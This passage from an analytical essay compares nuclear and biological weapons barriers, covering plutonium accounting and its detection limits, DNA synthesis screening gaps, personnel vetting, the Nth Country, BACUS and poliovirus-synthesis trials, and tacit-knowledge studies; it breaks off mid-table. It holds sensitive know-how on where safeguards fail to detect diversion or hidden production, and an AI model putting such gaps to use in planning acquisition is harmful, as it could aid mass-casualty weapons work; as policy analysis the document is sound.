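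Outsiders can also use nuclear material to estimate the size of an arsenal. SIPRI bases its estimates of the world's nuclear arsenals partly on how much plutonium and HEU each state has probably produced. These estimates have become more important since the last treaty requiring the United States and Russia to declare their deployed strategic weapons expired in February 2026. Outsiders have no comparable way to estimate the size of a biological arsenal.

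### Why production is hard to hide

The Manhattan Project spent more than four fifths of its money on Oak Ridge and Hanford, the sites that made fissile material. Los Alamos, where scientists designed the bomb, received about 4% of the money. On that evidence, a state that stole the complete design would have saved only a small part of the cost.

Large plants are still difficult to build. Japan's reprocessing plant at Rokkasho was due to open in 1997. When its operator announced another delay in December 2022, the plant was already 25 years late, according to the campaign group SRS Watch (2023). Japan had plenty of money and no need for secrecy. A state building such a plant secretly would have to do so without open help from the few countries that sell the technology. Harris puts the number of these countries at fewer than ten for enrichment, reprocessing and reactors together.

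Harris adds that work with nuclear material leaves traces that outsiders can detect, unlike work on a weapon's other parts. Gas centrifuge plants are easier to hide than the wartime enrichment plants because they need much smaller buildings.

### How inspectors balance the books

Safeguards work much like stocktaking in a warehouse. The operator of a plant measures the plutonium present at the start of a period (PB), adds whatever came in or formed there (X), subtracts whatever went out (Y), and compares the result with a new measurement at the end (PE):

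MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE

Inspectors check the operator's records against their own samples and measurements, and they use seals and cameras so they don't have to measure everything again. In a store that holds only sealed containers, "material unaccounted for" (MUF) should be zero, and any other result points to a bookkeeping mistake or a missing item. Where staff handle powders and solutions, some MUF is normal because every measurement has an error.

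Suppose a store holds 1,000 kg of plutonium and the operator can measure it to within 0.1%, or 1 kg. If a thief took a significant quantity, 8 kg, the loss would be eight times the uncertainty, and inspectors would almost certainly notice. The method works because plutonium does not multiply. New plutonium forms only when uranium absorbs neutrons, in practice in a reactor, and inspectors can estimate how much has formed from the power the reactor has generated.

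The method gets worse as plants get larger, because the error is a proportion of the plutonium measured while the significant quantity is a fixed weight. For reprocessing plants, the IAEA's glossary gives an expected error of 1%, a value that dates from the 1970s. Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion*, gives the formula that the IAEA once used for the smallest loss that accounting alone could be expected to detect:

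E = 3.29 × δ × A

Here δ is the relative error and A is the amount of plutonium that passes through between two stocktakings. The number 3.29 is twice 1.645. An inspector who raises the alarm whenever the gap exceeds 1.645 standard deviations will do so falsely 5% of the time. A real loss must be another 1.645 standard deviations above that threshold for the inspector to catch it 95% of the time.

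| Case | Relative error | Uncertainty | Smallest loss accounting should detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Store holding 1,000 kg | 0.1% | 1 kg | 3.3 kg |
| Fuel fabrication plant handling 1,000 kg | 0.5% | 5 kg | 16 kg |
| Reprocessing plant handling 1,000 kg | 1% | 10 kg | 33 kg |
| Reprocessing plant handling 6,600 kg | 1% | 66 kg | 217 kg |

The store passes even with the Energy Department's 4 kg. The last row uses the amount of plutonium that Japanese utilities expect Rokkasho to separate each year at full capacity. Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who assumed a somewhat higher throughput, estimated in 1990 that a loss there would have to reach 246 kg, or more than 30 significant quantities, before accounting could reliably detect it. PNNL, an American government laboratory, dates the problem to the late 1970s, when the throughput of a new plant at Barnwell, South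 Carolina, made the IAEA's goals hard to meet.

Operators can take inventory more often. With a measurement error of 1%, a plant would meet the 8 kg standard if it took inventory after every 243 kg of plutonium, or about 27 times a year at Rokkasho's planned rate. But someone who took a little plutonium between inventories could keep each loss within the measurement error.

Lyman, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists and a critic of the plutonium industry, describes several large gaps that took years to resolve:

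- At a plant in Tokai, Japan, that made plutonium fuel, powder stuck to the equipment, and by 1994 the gap had reached about 69 kg. The operator spent $100 million on cleaning out and replacing equipment, and took until late 1996 to bring it below 10 kg.
- In 2003 Japan admitted that the reprocessing plant at Tokai had measured 206 kg less plutonium since 1977 than it should have received. It later put most of this down to waste and radioactive decay, which left 59 kg unexplained.
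- At the THORP plant in Britain, a broken pipe leaked dissolved fuel containing about 190 kg of plutonium inside the plant. The accounting staff were the first to notice, eight months after the leak began.

Lyman does not show that any of this plutonium went into a weapon, but for the larger gaps, accounting alone could not have ruled it out. His examples are a fair objection to the claim that inspectors can track every kilogram, but a weaker one to the view that material is a chokepoint. Anyone diverting plutonium would also have to get past seals, cameras and guards, which the formula does not include, and nearly all the large reprocessing plants are in states that already have the bomb.

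A more serious limit is that the accounts cover only what a state declares. Since 1997 the IAEA has offered states an Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and wider access. According to Lyman, the agency's head of safeguards conceded that even the protocol would not guarantee that inspectors find every hidden plant.

### Why the same method fails in biology

One bacterium becomes 1,048,576 cells after 20 doublings if all its descendants keep dividing. The common gut bacterium *E. coli* can do this in about seven hours, and the million cells weigh about a millionth of a gram. Someone who took a trace of a culture could therefore grow as much as the laboratory had, and the laboratory would find no mass missing.

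For living agents, an inspector cannot check X in the safeguards equation, because the stock can grow wherever someone feeds it and keeps it warm. No fixed weight can serve as the significant quantity either, since one living cell may be enough to start a stock. Toxins are a partial exception. They are chemicals and do not reproduce, so American rules exempt small weights of them from control but set no such threshold for living agents. Turning a large culture into a working weapon still takes much more work, so these facts show only that nobody can control the early steps by weighing material.

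The Federal Select Agent Program, which licenses American laboratories to hold dangerous pathogens and toxins, received nine reports of losses in 2024 and none of theft. In one case, the laboratory recovered what it had lost. The other eight were record-keeping problems, such as staff using up or destroying a sample without updating the inventory. This is a good record for vials, but it doesn't show whether anyone copied the contents of one.

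Many of these organisms also live outside laboratories. In 2024, hospitals and other laboratories sent the programme 1,484 reports of select agents they had identified through diagnosis or checking. In 161 of these cases, the sample came from a person infected with one of the bacteria that cause brucellosis, a disease people catch from livestock. Of the 231 transfers the programme approved that year, 75 came from unregistered senders who had imported the agent or found it in a diagnostic sample. For most agents on the list, a register of approved holders therefore cannot account for all the material. Smallpox is a rare exception, since it no longer circulates and officially survives in only two laboratories.

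The equipment is just as hard to track. Gorman argues in *Biosecurity and Secrecy Policy* that materials for other weapons of mass destruction suit tight control because their uses are limited and costly, whereas the equipment for biology is nearly everywhere, including in schools and clinics. Laboratories buy their reagents from ordinary catalogues, and made-to-order DNA has become a commodity too. Companies charged roughly ten dollars or more per base pair (one letter of the genetic code) around 2000, and around ten cents by about 2020.

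The price of ingredients can be a misleading guide to the cost of killing, though. Gorman also repeats an estimate, which assumes that the weapon works, that killing one person would cost $1 with a biological weapon, $1,000 with a chemical one and $1 million with a nuclear one. Bioterrorists have killed so few people that their actual cost per death has been far above $1.

### One treaty with inspectors and one without

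IAEA inspectors applied safeguards in 190 states in 2024, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, although its formal ban is broader than the nuclear treaty's because it exempts no one. Harris compared the two and found that only civilian nuclear work had international oversight.

From 1995 to 2001, governments negotiated a protocol that would have added on-site inspections to the convention, but the United States rejected it. Harris notes that American biotechnology and pharmaceutical companies had opposed the inspections. Politics was therefore part of the reason the protocol failed, but the inspectors would also have had a harder job than their nuclear colleagues. Nuclear inspectors can check a plant by accounting for its material, whereas inspectors at a vaccine factory would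 have had to judge whether its size, staff, records and safety equipment fitted its stated purpose, which gives a government more room to argue. Even so, such visits would probably have made it harder for a member of the convention to run a programme as large as the Soviet one.

Apart from the select agent rules, the United States has no overarching law on laboratory safety and security with enforceable penalties, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity*.

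### Gene synthesis screening

Biology has no natural chokepoint, so some governments and companies have tried to create one where customers order DNA. Under gene synthesis screening, the seller compares the ordered sequence with those of dangerous organisms and toxins, and checks who the customer is and whether they have a legitimate use for it. If something looks wrong, the seller asks questions or refuses the order.

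Screening of synthetic DNA orders began as a voluntary practice. By 2016 two industry associations had promised to screen orders, and the US government had issued guidelines. In 2024 the White House told researchers with federal money to buy synthetic DNA only from sellers that screen. President Trump's May 2025 order on biological research gave officials 90 days to revise or replace these rules, and they missed the deadline. At the start of 2026 no American statute required companies to screen orders, and bills to require it, the first from 2023, had not passed. Because the American rules applied only to buyers with federal funding, a seller whose customers had none could ignore them.

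A law that bound every seller would close that gap but still not create a full chokepoint. People can get many agents from nature or from other laboratories without ordering any DNA. Some sellers operate in countries with no rules, and benchtop machines that make DNA could let a customer avoid sellers altogether. Screening should matter most for viruses that no longer circulate, because a person without a sample has few other ways to get one.

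Harris lists screening beside a similar promise by exporters of nuclear power plants to vet their customers. Those exporters' checks supplement an international count of nuclear material. Biology has no such count, so it relies more on screening. If a dangerous order passes screening, nobody is likely to find the mistake later in an inventory.

### How many people are vetted

At the end of 2024, the Federal Select Agent Program had approved 8,902 people to work with select agents at 230 universities, companies, government laboratories and other organizations. It granted 4,210 approvals that year, including renewals.

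The nuclear equivalent is a clearance from the Department of Energy. No comparable public total is available, but the flow of cases suggests a larger group. The department reported processing times for 3,139 clearances in a single quarter of fiscal 2023, according to ClearanceJobs, a news site for people who hold them. That is about 12,500 a year, or three times the number of select agent approvals. If each holder comes up for review every five to ten years, the total would be roughly 60,000 to 125,000. This is a rough guess, but the numbers were large in the past. GAO's *Nuclear Security* (1993), a report by Congress's audit office, put the department's backlog at about 135,000 cases in 1988.

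The nuclear check is also much more thorough. It can include interviews with neighbours and colleagues, a drug test and a search of financial records, according to the Department of Energy's *Defense Nuclear Security*. For select agents, the FBI runs an electronic search for specific legal bars, such as a serious criminal conviction. In 2024 it found 18 people whom the law excluded, seven of them because they were in the country unlawfully. Such a search is unlikely to reveal a grievance or a secret loyalty.

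The biological community is larger than the nuclear one only among people the state has not vetted. American universities award more than 100,000 bachelor's degrees a year in biological and biomedical subjects, more than ten times the number of people approved to handle select agents. PubMed, the main index of biomedical literature, adds well over a million papers a year. Nearly all of these graduates and authors work without any security check.

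Universities teach both biology and nuclear physics to people without security clearances. Biology students can practise on harmless bacteria and learn methods that also work on dangerous ones. Physics students can learn how fission works, but they will probably never handle plutonium, because almost nobody outside a few guarded sites has any. Few people have practical experience with fissile material partly because the material is scarce.

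### Klaus Fuchs and the limits of vetting

Vetting also has to work every time. Klaus Fuchs was a German physicist and communist who fled to Britain in 1933 and joined its atomic research in 1941. British security officials had a report of his politics but cleared him, and the Americans accepted that clearance when he came to the United States with a British team. From August 1944 he worked at Los Alamos, where guards controlled the gates and censors read the mail. In June 1945, a few weeks before the first nuclear test, he gave a courier for Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. He confessed in January 1950, and a British court sentenced him to 14 years in prison.

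Theodore Hall, a young American physicist at the same laboratory, also leaked secrets to the Soviet Union, and had decided to do so independently. Soviet scientists could compare reports from two sources who did not know of each other, which made a planted falsehood less likely. Los Alamos lost no plutonium through either man. Someone can copy a secret, as they can a bacterium, and leave the original where it was.

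The Soviet Union tested a close copy of the American bomb in August 1949. Common estimates are that spying saved it a year or two. It had very good physicists and an excellent description of a working weapon, but it still needed four years, during which it had to find uranium, build a reactor and produce the plutonium. The case is strong evidence against the idea that a small, vetted community can keep a secret from a determined state. It also suggests that the secret was much less useful to anyone who could not build the plants.

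An insider in biology may be able to make a weapon without a state's help, whereas Fuchs could pass on what he knew about the bomb but could not have built one alone. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist who worked with anthrax at Fort Detrick, sent the anthrax letters of 2001. He died before any trial, and a National Academies panel later found that the scientific evidence alone was not enough to determine where the anthrax came from. If the FBI was right, the culprit was one of the few people the government had trusted with the organism, and he turned his access into a weapon by himself.

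The US Energy Department set up a programme against insider threats in 2014. GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2023) found that more than eight years later the department still had not put all the required measures in place.

### What the totals leave out

Neither clearances nor approvals measure skill. The department's clearance covers access to classified information or nuclear material, so a guard or an electrician may need one, while a physicist who could contribute a great deal to a weapon may not have one. Officials must cancel a clearance within two days of hearing that the holder no longer needs it, so a designer who retires drops out of the count even though he still has decades of experience.

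The biological figures err in the opposite direction by counting far too many people. Few biology graduates have worked with a dangerous pathogen, and fewer still know how to keep one potent through storage and release. That skill is uncommon even among people approved to handle select agents, who mostly work on diagnosis, treatment and basic research. Counting individuals also misses knowledge that teams hold collectively.

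A count of the people who have worked on a weapons programme, broken down by stage of the work, would be more useful. Governments know some of this about their own former staff, but they have good reason not to publish it, since recruiters could also use a list of those staff to decide whom to approach.

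## Experiments in which outsiders worked from open sources

Four projects between 1964 and 2002 bear on what a capable newcomer could do without access to secrets, which counting people does not show. Two produced paper designs for nuclear weapons, one produced harmless bacteria in a small plant, and one produced infectious virus from a published genetic sequence.

| Trial | Who took part | What they had | Task | How the result was judged | Never attempted |
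|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nth Country Experiment, Livermore, 1964–67 | Three physicists with new doctorates and no weapons experience | Unclassified literature, and calculations and experiments by laboratory staff | Design a credible fission weapon | Laboratory staff assessed how it would perform | Making the material, building the weapon, testing it |
| Phillips's paper, Princeton, 1976 | One undergraduate | Public sources | Show that a student could design a bomb | University grade | Obtaining material, building anything |
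| Project BACUS, Nevada, about 1999–2000 | A few microbiologists and engineers with no weapons background | About $1.6 million, commercial equipment, harmless bacteria | Set up a small production plant and see whether outsiders could detect it | Measurements by the sponsoring agency | Obtaining a dangerous organism, making a weapon, releasing it |
| Poliovirus synthesis, Stony Brook, 2002 | Specialists in poliovirus | The published sequence, made-to-order DNA, an established laboratory | Make infectious virus without a natural sample | Tests in cells and mice, then journal review | Large-scale production, making a weapon |

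### Three physicists at Livermore

In 1963 President Kennedy warned that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by the 1970s. Officials called the next state to get the bomb the "Nth country". In the spring of 1964 the weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, asked two young physicists, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to act as that country's bomb designers. Robert Selden joined them a year later, and Pipkorn left before the project ended.

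*Postshot Activities of the Nth Country Experiment* (Dobson, Selden and Frank, 1969) sets out the experiment's rules. The physicists could use only unclassified literature. Laboratory staff would do calculations and experiments for them, but only with methods from the open literature. The design had to have a "militarily significant yield", which the organisers explained as enough for a few such weapons to affect a small nation's foreign relations. The organisers ignored the production of nuclear material and ruled out engineering and fabrication, so the trial covered only the design.

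The physicists needed security clearances because anything they worked out about weapons was Restricted Data. They communicated with the supervising committee only in writing, so that nobody would give anything away by looking surprised. The committee answered only the questions they asked. The report compares the committee to a New Englander who tells a tourist that the road goes to Boston but doesn't mention that the tourist is driving the wrong way. This practice handicapped the physicists, who found that thinking of the right questions was a major part of the problem.

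They submitted their final design in December 1966, after about three person-years of work, almost half of it spent on writing up. They had chosen the harder of the two wartime bomb designs, partly because it was more interesting. Two Livermore reviewers remarked that a real government might have cared more about quick results. In April 1967 the laboratory held an imaginary test and gave the physicists a party, with a cake to welcome them as the sixth member of the nuclear club.

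It is still uncertain how well the bomb would have worked. Wellerstein (2012), in *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, argues against citing the experiment as proof that nuclear weapons are easy to design. The laboratory's reviewers had better computer codes than the physicists, and their calculations disagreed with some of the physicists' numbers. In the few sentences that censors left in, the reviewers also wrote that confidence in the expected yield was unwarranted. Decades later, Dobson recalled that James Frank, the weapons designer who edited the reports, had privately told him the bomb would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order as Hiroshima. This was the best evidence of success that Wellerstein could find, and his own hunch was a yield of a few kilotons at most.

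The National Security Archive (2025), which collects declassified documents, has since published the 1969 report and a State Department notice for one of the physicists' briefings. The notice describes the design as workable, and in the report Frank tells officials that the experiment's success is an unclassified fact. So the laboratory did regard the experiment as a success, which Wellerstein could not establish from the earlier release. But Frank had helped run the experiment, and whoever wrote the notice had learned of the result from a briefing. According to the 1969 report, the laboratory gave the physicists their test results in April 1967, before the briefings began, which is hard to reconcile with Dobson's memory. The design would probably have exploded, perhaps with much less force than the physicists predicted, but the calculations that could settle this are still secret.

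The physicists claimed success only for a fission bomb. They thought their design was credible without a test, but saw no way to design a credible hydrogen bomb without one. Howard Morland's article in the *Progressive* case later described the idea behind the hydrogen bomb, but someone who understood that idea would still be far from knowing whether a particular device would work.

An appendix to the laboratory's summary report listed plutonium production, which the designers had been allowed to skip, as the major expense. It estimated that the plant would cost about $60 million, plus $10 million a year for fuel and the salaries of several hundred people. On those figures, the whole design took about one per cent, or less, of the labour needed to run the plant for a year.

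Frank did not think that just any three physicists could have done it. Livermore selected its staff strictly and its postdoctoral researchers more strictly still, and he placed these three in the top quarter of Americans with physics doctorates. But they arrived with no training in several of the subjects they needed. They also knew that a bomb was possible and could read twenty years of published research in related fields, advantages that the wartime scientists at Los Alamos lacked but every later country has had.

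Outsiders cannot check how well the physicists were isolated. The physicists recorded what they knew about weapons beforehand and the possible security leaks they noticed at the laboratory and in the literature, but the Energy Department has withheld the substance of both, and even the list of public works they read.

### A student's design

In 1976 John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate working without a laboratory's support, used public information to write a paper on how to design an atomic bomb. He took a seminar on arms control taught by Harold Feiveson and the physicist Freeman Dyson, and needed a good mark in it, according to Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Rally 'Round the Cannon*. He wanted to persuade the government to control plutonium more strictly by showing that someone with his ordinary record could design a bomb. Zhang and Henderson, in *AI "Born Secret"?*, quote his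 reasoning: "if I could design a bomb, almost any intelligent person could."

This does not follow, even if the design was good. Most intelligent people are not studying physics at one of the best universities in the world, as Phillips was. There is also little public evidence that the design was good. Time reports that he got an A and that the government classified the paper, but a teacher can give an A for research and clear thinking, and the legal definition of Restricted Data does not require a design to work. Wellerstein notes that critics objected to both Phillips's design and Livermore's on the grounds that nobody can be confident in such a design without experience from testing.

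Phillips's paper therefore adds little to what Livermore had already found about bomb design. It is better evidence of how much the open literature contained, since one student, working alone and with no one to run calculations for him, gathered enough from it to worry officials.

### A germ plant in the desert

Project BACUS tested production rather than design. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency, a Pentagon body that deals with weapons of mass destruction, wanted to know how difficult and expensive a small germ plant would be to build. According to an agency spokeswoman in AlterNet's *A Visit to a Government Germ Factory* (2001), it also wanted to know whether such a plant would give off "signatures" that outsiders could detect.

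The agency used microbiologists and engineers with experience typical of the drug or pesticide industries, but no germ warfare experts. They set up the plant in an old recreation hall and barbershop at the Nevada Test Site, a former nuclear testing ground. *Secret Nevada lab used off-the-shelf products to create anthrax* (Lowy, 2001) reports that they were producing significant quantities of bacteria within weeks. The agency ran the plant in winter and summer, with sensors around it and farther away. It looked for the kinds of clues that give away illegal drug laboratories, such as unusual purchases, smells or heat, and found nothing significant.

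The team made no anthrax, despite the headline. A spokeswoman said at a U.S. Department of Defense *News Briefing* (2001) that the plant had produced only simulants, which are harmless organisms that stand in for dangerous ones. The team therefore never had to obtain a dangerous strain or avoid being infected by it. It also did not try to spread the bacteria, and it did not turn them into a weapon, which officials thought would violate the Biological Weapons Convention.

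Jay Davis, who had headed the agency, told Lowy that terrorists could use such a plant to grow enough anthrax to kill 10,000 people in a large city. That number depends on the steps the project left out. Davis said the real question was how well an attacker could disperse the germs, and pointed out that the anthrax then in the post had made only a few people ill.

Judging by the accounts from 2001, the project was good evidence that people with ordinary industrial experience could grow bacteria in quantity, which is one stage of making a biological weapon. The Bipartisan WMD Terrorism Research Center's *Bio-Response Report Card* (2011) claimed more than the project showed, calling it the first hard evidence that non-state actors could produce sophisticated biological weapons. Emptywheel's *Project BACUS Facility at Dugway Has Both Fermentation and Weaponization Capabilities* (2011) quotes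 the passage.

The agency's more novel finding was that a small plant of this kind gives sensors very little to detect. A plutonium plant, by contrast, needs a reactor and hundreds of staff. But the project did not show how well a terrorist could hide such a plant. *Nevada Test Site*, GlobalSecurity's page on the project, explains that the agency chose an abandoned building in a closed part of the test site because the place was secure. A terrorist's plant in a city would have neighbours, perhaps a landlord, and staff who were breaking the law and might talk. The project stayed hidden from the White House through ordinary government secrecy, since the Pentagon never reported it, according to *U.S. Germ Warfare Research Pushes Treaty Limits* (Miller, Engelberg and Broad, 2001).

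### Poliovirus from a published sequence

In July 2002 Jeronimo Cello, Aniko Paul and Eckard Wimmer, of the State University of New York at Stony Brook, described in *Chemical Synthesis of Poliovirus cDNA* how they had made poliovirus without starting from a natural sample. In 1981 virologists had published the sequence of its genome, which is about 7,500 letters long. The team bought short pieces of matching DNA from a commercial supplier, assembled them, and used the result to produce virus that infected cells and paralysed specially bred mice. The project took about three years, with money from the Pentagon's research agency.

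This is the best evidence of the four, because the team had an actual virus to test and other laboratories could repeat the work. The synthetic virus was much weaker in mice than the natural one, probably because of small changes the team had made to tell the two apart.

But the three scientists were hardly outsiders. Wimmer's laboratory had studied poliovirus for decades, had helped work out its sequence, and had developed the technique the team used in the final stage. Kathleen Vogel, who studies the role of skill in weapons work, later interviewed scientists about that technique and found that even experienced people could have trouble reproducing it from written instructions. The experiment does not show what someone new to the field could have done with the same sequence and ordered DNA.

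The work also produced a virus that was not scarce. Poliovirus still circulated in several countries in 2002, many laboratories kept it, and widespread vaccination would have made it a poor weapon. The synthesis had taken three years, and viruses no longer found in nature, for which the method matters more, can have far longer genomes. Time and genome length soon became less of an obstacle. In 2003 another American team assembled a slightly shorter virus, one that infects only bacteria, in about two weeks, and a Canadian group later made horsepox, whose genome is more than 25 times as long as that of poliovirus.

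### What one success can prove

A single success proves that a task is possible, but it is little evidence of how many other people could do it. If only one team in twenty were capable of the task, a trial with one randomly chosen team would still succeed 5% of the time, which is about the usual threshold for ruling out chance. These teams were also not chosen at random, and student bomb designs that received poor marks go unreported.

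A state that wants a bomb can usually find a few physicists as good as Dobson and Selden, so the Livermore trial is a reasonable model of a state's design team. It is a poor model of a terrorist group, which would have trouble recruiting such people but could also accept a much smaller explosion than the trial's rules required. Decades later, Selden thought a terrorist group could succeed if it was "really technically savvy" and had a lot of resources. Similarly, a government could hire virologists like those at Stony Brook much more easily than a lone attacker could acquire their skills.

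The people who judged the Livermore and Nevada trials were close to the projects. Livermore assessed a trial it had designed, and the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, whose job was to counter such threats, reported that the threat was serious. Both may still be right, and Livermore, whose work depended on secret weapons design, had no obvious reason to exaggerate what three newcomers could do without its secrets. But outsiders have seen neither Livermore's calculations nor the full results from Nevada, parts of which stayed classified. Only the poliovirus result went through ordinary scientific review.

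None of the projects had a comparison group. If Livermore had given a second team of new physicists the same task and full access to its files, the difference in time and quality would have measured how much secrecy hindered the first team. Without that comparison, it is unclear whether secrecy accounted for almost none of the designers' three person-years or most of them. Some later trials with AI models have included such a comparison.

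The nuclear trials still suggest that by the mid-1960s able physicists could produce a plausible first-generation design despite secrecy, so the main barrier was probably something else. It could have been the fissile material or the practical skill needed to turn a design into a working device. The organisers excluded both, so the trials cannot show which mattered more. The National Academies committee of 2004 described both as far more difficult to obtain than an understanding of the principles. It also reported that some scientists believed a small group could assemble a crude bomb from highly enriched uranium using knowledge that had long been public. If those scientists are right, the material is almost the only barrier to that kind of weapon. Nobody has tested this, and a government could test it fully only by building a bomb.

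Biological trials face the same difficulty. BACUS stopped well short of a weapon, yet it was one of three secret American projects that provoked a legal dispute when they became public. Brugger reports in *International Reaction to Secret U.S. Bio-Weapons Research Muted* that a former general counsel of the US arms control agency rejected the government's claim that such work complied with the convention. A lawful experiment can therefore test the early stages of making a biological weapon far more fully than the late ones, which probably makes the whole task look easier than it is.

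The poliovirus work nevertheless shows a difference between the two fields. A skilled laboratory with a perfect description of a virus can order the parts and make it, whereas even a perfect description of plutonium doesn't provide the metal. For a virus that no longer exists in nature, the published sequence can therefore replace the scarce material. Secrecy about such viruses might have protected more than it did in first-generation bomb design, where governments tried much harder to maintain it.

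## What histories of weapons programmes show about skill

Governments and groups that tried to build real weapons had to do the practical work that the open-source trials left out. Several scholars have studied these programmes, mostly by interviewing participants, and conclude that lack of skill and poor management held them back at least as much as missing information did. If they are right, biologists gave away less by publishing than the usual comparison with nuclear weapons suggests.

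### What nuclear designers know

In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, the Edinburgh sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued, against the common view, that nuclear weapons could be uninvented even though their physics is in the textbooks. They argued that design also depends on tacit knowledge, which is lost when the people who have it die without training successors. After a pause of perhaps two generations, in their view, a state that had kept all the documents would still have to reinvent much of the weapon.

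MacKenzie's later book *Knowing Machines* sets out their evidence in full. They studied the wartime work at Los Alamos and the record of how other countries got the bomb. They also interviewed nearly fifty current and retired staff of the American weapons laboratories. The interviewers had no security clearances and asked only about unclassified matters.

The wartime physicists expected design to be the easy part. Mackenzie and Spinardi report in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* that Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos because the work would be too simple. The laboratory ended up with several thousand staff, many of them working on engineering problems the physicists had underestimated.

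The designers also said they needed judgement to know when to trust their computer programs, which ran to as many as a million lines and predicted how a weapon would behave. One tried to write a secret textbook on weapons design and found he couldn't. A newcomer with the right physics background took about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to train fully, working beside older colleagues. The United States had only about 50 to 70 experienced designers in the late 1980s, according to differing estimates given to the sociologists.

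MacKenzie acknowledges that these people had a motive to stress judgement, since many opposed a ban on the nuclear tests through which they had acquired it. He also accepts that they had worked on advanced weapons with small margins for error, so their experience may not apply to a simple first bomb.

The record of other programmes is mixed. Livermore, the second American laboratory, had access to Los Alamos's documents, yet its first two tests, in 1953, failed, and the first left the bomb's tower standing. It did not succeed until 1955, though partly because it had chosen not to copy Los Alamos designs. The Soviet Union and Britain both tried to copy the American plutonium bomb, and both took longer than the Americans had taken to invent it, even though Britain had several scientists who had worked on the original.

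However, the first test in every other country seems to have worked, which MacKenzie concedes is evidence against his argument. The early programmes also had to make their own fissile material, so nobody can tell how many of those years were spent on design. The argument is therefore convincing about advanced arsenals but much less so about a first, simple weapon. The sociologists did not rule out that someone willing to take short cuts could build a crude device fairly quickly.

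The American laboratories have in effect been testing the argument since 1992, when the United States stopped nuclear testing. In 2005 the head of the US nuclear security agency told Slate, for *When Knowledge Is an Endangered Thing*, that the working designers who had taken a weapon from concept to service would fit in one bus. The laboratories have since trained a new generation with simulations and smaller experiments. Their senior managers still say that confidence in the weapons rests on expert judgement, according to the Institute for Advanced Study's *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works If You Can't Test*. So the skill has survived more than thirty years without tests, but in laboratories that never closed. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, considers what would happen if they closed, and treats the erosion of tacit knowledge as one factor that would make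 disarmament hard to reverse.

### Why later nuclear programmes took longer

If missing information had been the main barrier, later programmes should have been quicker, because they had more published science and better computers. They were slower. Hymans, in *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions*, a 2012 book, compares the programmes that began before and after 1970. McAllister, Chase and colleagues (2013), in *Roundtable, Volume VI, No. 3*, a set of reviews with a reply from Hymans, give his figures:

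| Programmes begun | Number | Successes | Average time to success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1940s to 1960s | 7 | 7 | About 7 years |
| 1970 onwards | 10 | 3 | About 17 years |

Of the ten later programmes, three succeeded, in South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea. Six failed, in Libya, South Korea, Yugoslavia, Brazil, Iraq and Syria, and Iran's was unresolved when Hymans wrote. Chance is unlikely to explain why all seven early programmes succeeded. If the ten successes had fallen at random among the 17 programmes, that would have happened less than 1% of the time.

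Hymans, a political scientist, blames bad management when weapons programmes do poorly. In his view, scientists do well when they have ample resources, control over their own work and a reason to care about it, such as national pride. Rulers who hold power personally and face few rules or independent institutions tend to interfere, and the work suffers. He tested this on detailed histories of the programmes in Iraq, China, Yugoslavia and Argentina, and looked more briefly at other countries. He also used a numerical index of government capacity, but calls it crude and relies little on it.

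China is his example of good management. According to a review for the Carnegie Endowment, Nie Rongzhen, the general in charge, had the freedom to run the project well, and China tested a bomb after about five years. In Yugoslavia, Tito ordered a bomb after India's 1974 test, but many of the scientists who might have built it had moved abroad. In Iraq, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law took over the programme in 1987 and subjected its scientists to suffocating political control.

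The reviewers accepted that management matters but doubted that it explains so much. Gaurav Kampani pointed out that Saddam largely left his scientists alone from 1981 to 1987, yet they achieved little. He blamed Iraq's weak industry, its shortage of technical staff, and a chief scientist who kept colleagues from sharing information. Matthew Fuhrmann noted that the Soviet Union, which was hardly bound by rules, ran the second-fastest programme in history. Hymans replied that a country's institutions only make good or bad management more likely, and that an exceptional manager like Nie can overcome them. This is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to refute, because any success under a bad government can be attributed to a good manager.

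A shortage of fissile material is a competing explanation for the failures. The Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970, the year Hymans uses to divide his cases, and suppliers of nuclear technology became more careful soon afterwards. As far as is publicly known, none of the six states that failed had made enough fissile material for a bomb.

The two explanations overlap because making fissile material also takes skill. Iraq obtained a good deal of published knowledge and foreign equipment. After Israel bombed its reactor in 1981, Iraq had to rely on enriching uranium, which is harder than getting plutonium from a reactor. MacKenzie reports that a lack of skilled people held back both enrichment and weapon design. Fissile material is thus a chokepoint partly because few organisations can run the plants that produce it.

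### Why the nuclear model misleads in biology

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues in *Barriers to bioweapons* (2012), and in a book with a similar title two years later, that the main obstacles to making biological weapons are in production and scale-up, which require experienced teams that stay together under good managers. Organisms and equipment are fairly easy to get, so a country that has both can look closer to a weapon than it is. She therefore thinks analysts go wrong when they judge biological programmes the way they judge nuclear ones, where the material a programme has or can make is usually the right thing to look at.

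Her main evidence is an oral history, for which she and a colleague interviewed former scientists, technicians, managers and administrators from the American and Soviet programmes. She also did two years of fieldwork in Kazakhstan, where part of the Soviet programme had been based. For three smaller programmes, she relied more on published records.

In the Hear This Idea podcast episode *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley gave two examples of how long scientists took to learn weapons work. In the 1970s the Soviet Union set up Vector, a virus research centre, under a well-known smallpox expert and staffed it with capable scientists from a nearby university. They needed about five years to learn the work, even with training from people at an older weapons facility. Veterans of the American programme, which had nobody to learn from, told her it took them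 about two decades to understand their agents well enough to use them as weapons. She added that experience with one organism helps little with another, so a team that fails and switches agents has to start again.

Her book compares five programmes:

| Programme | Length and cost | Problems in the organisation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 27 years, about $700 million | Low priority, poor coordination, repeated reorganisation | A small arsenal that did not suit military plans |
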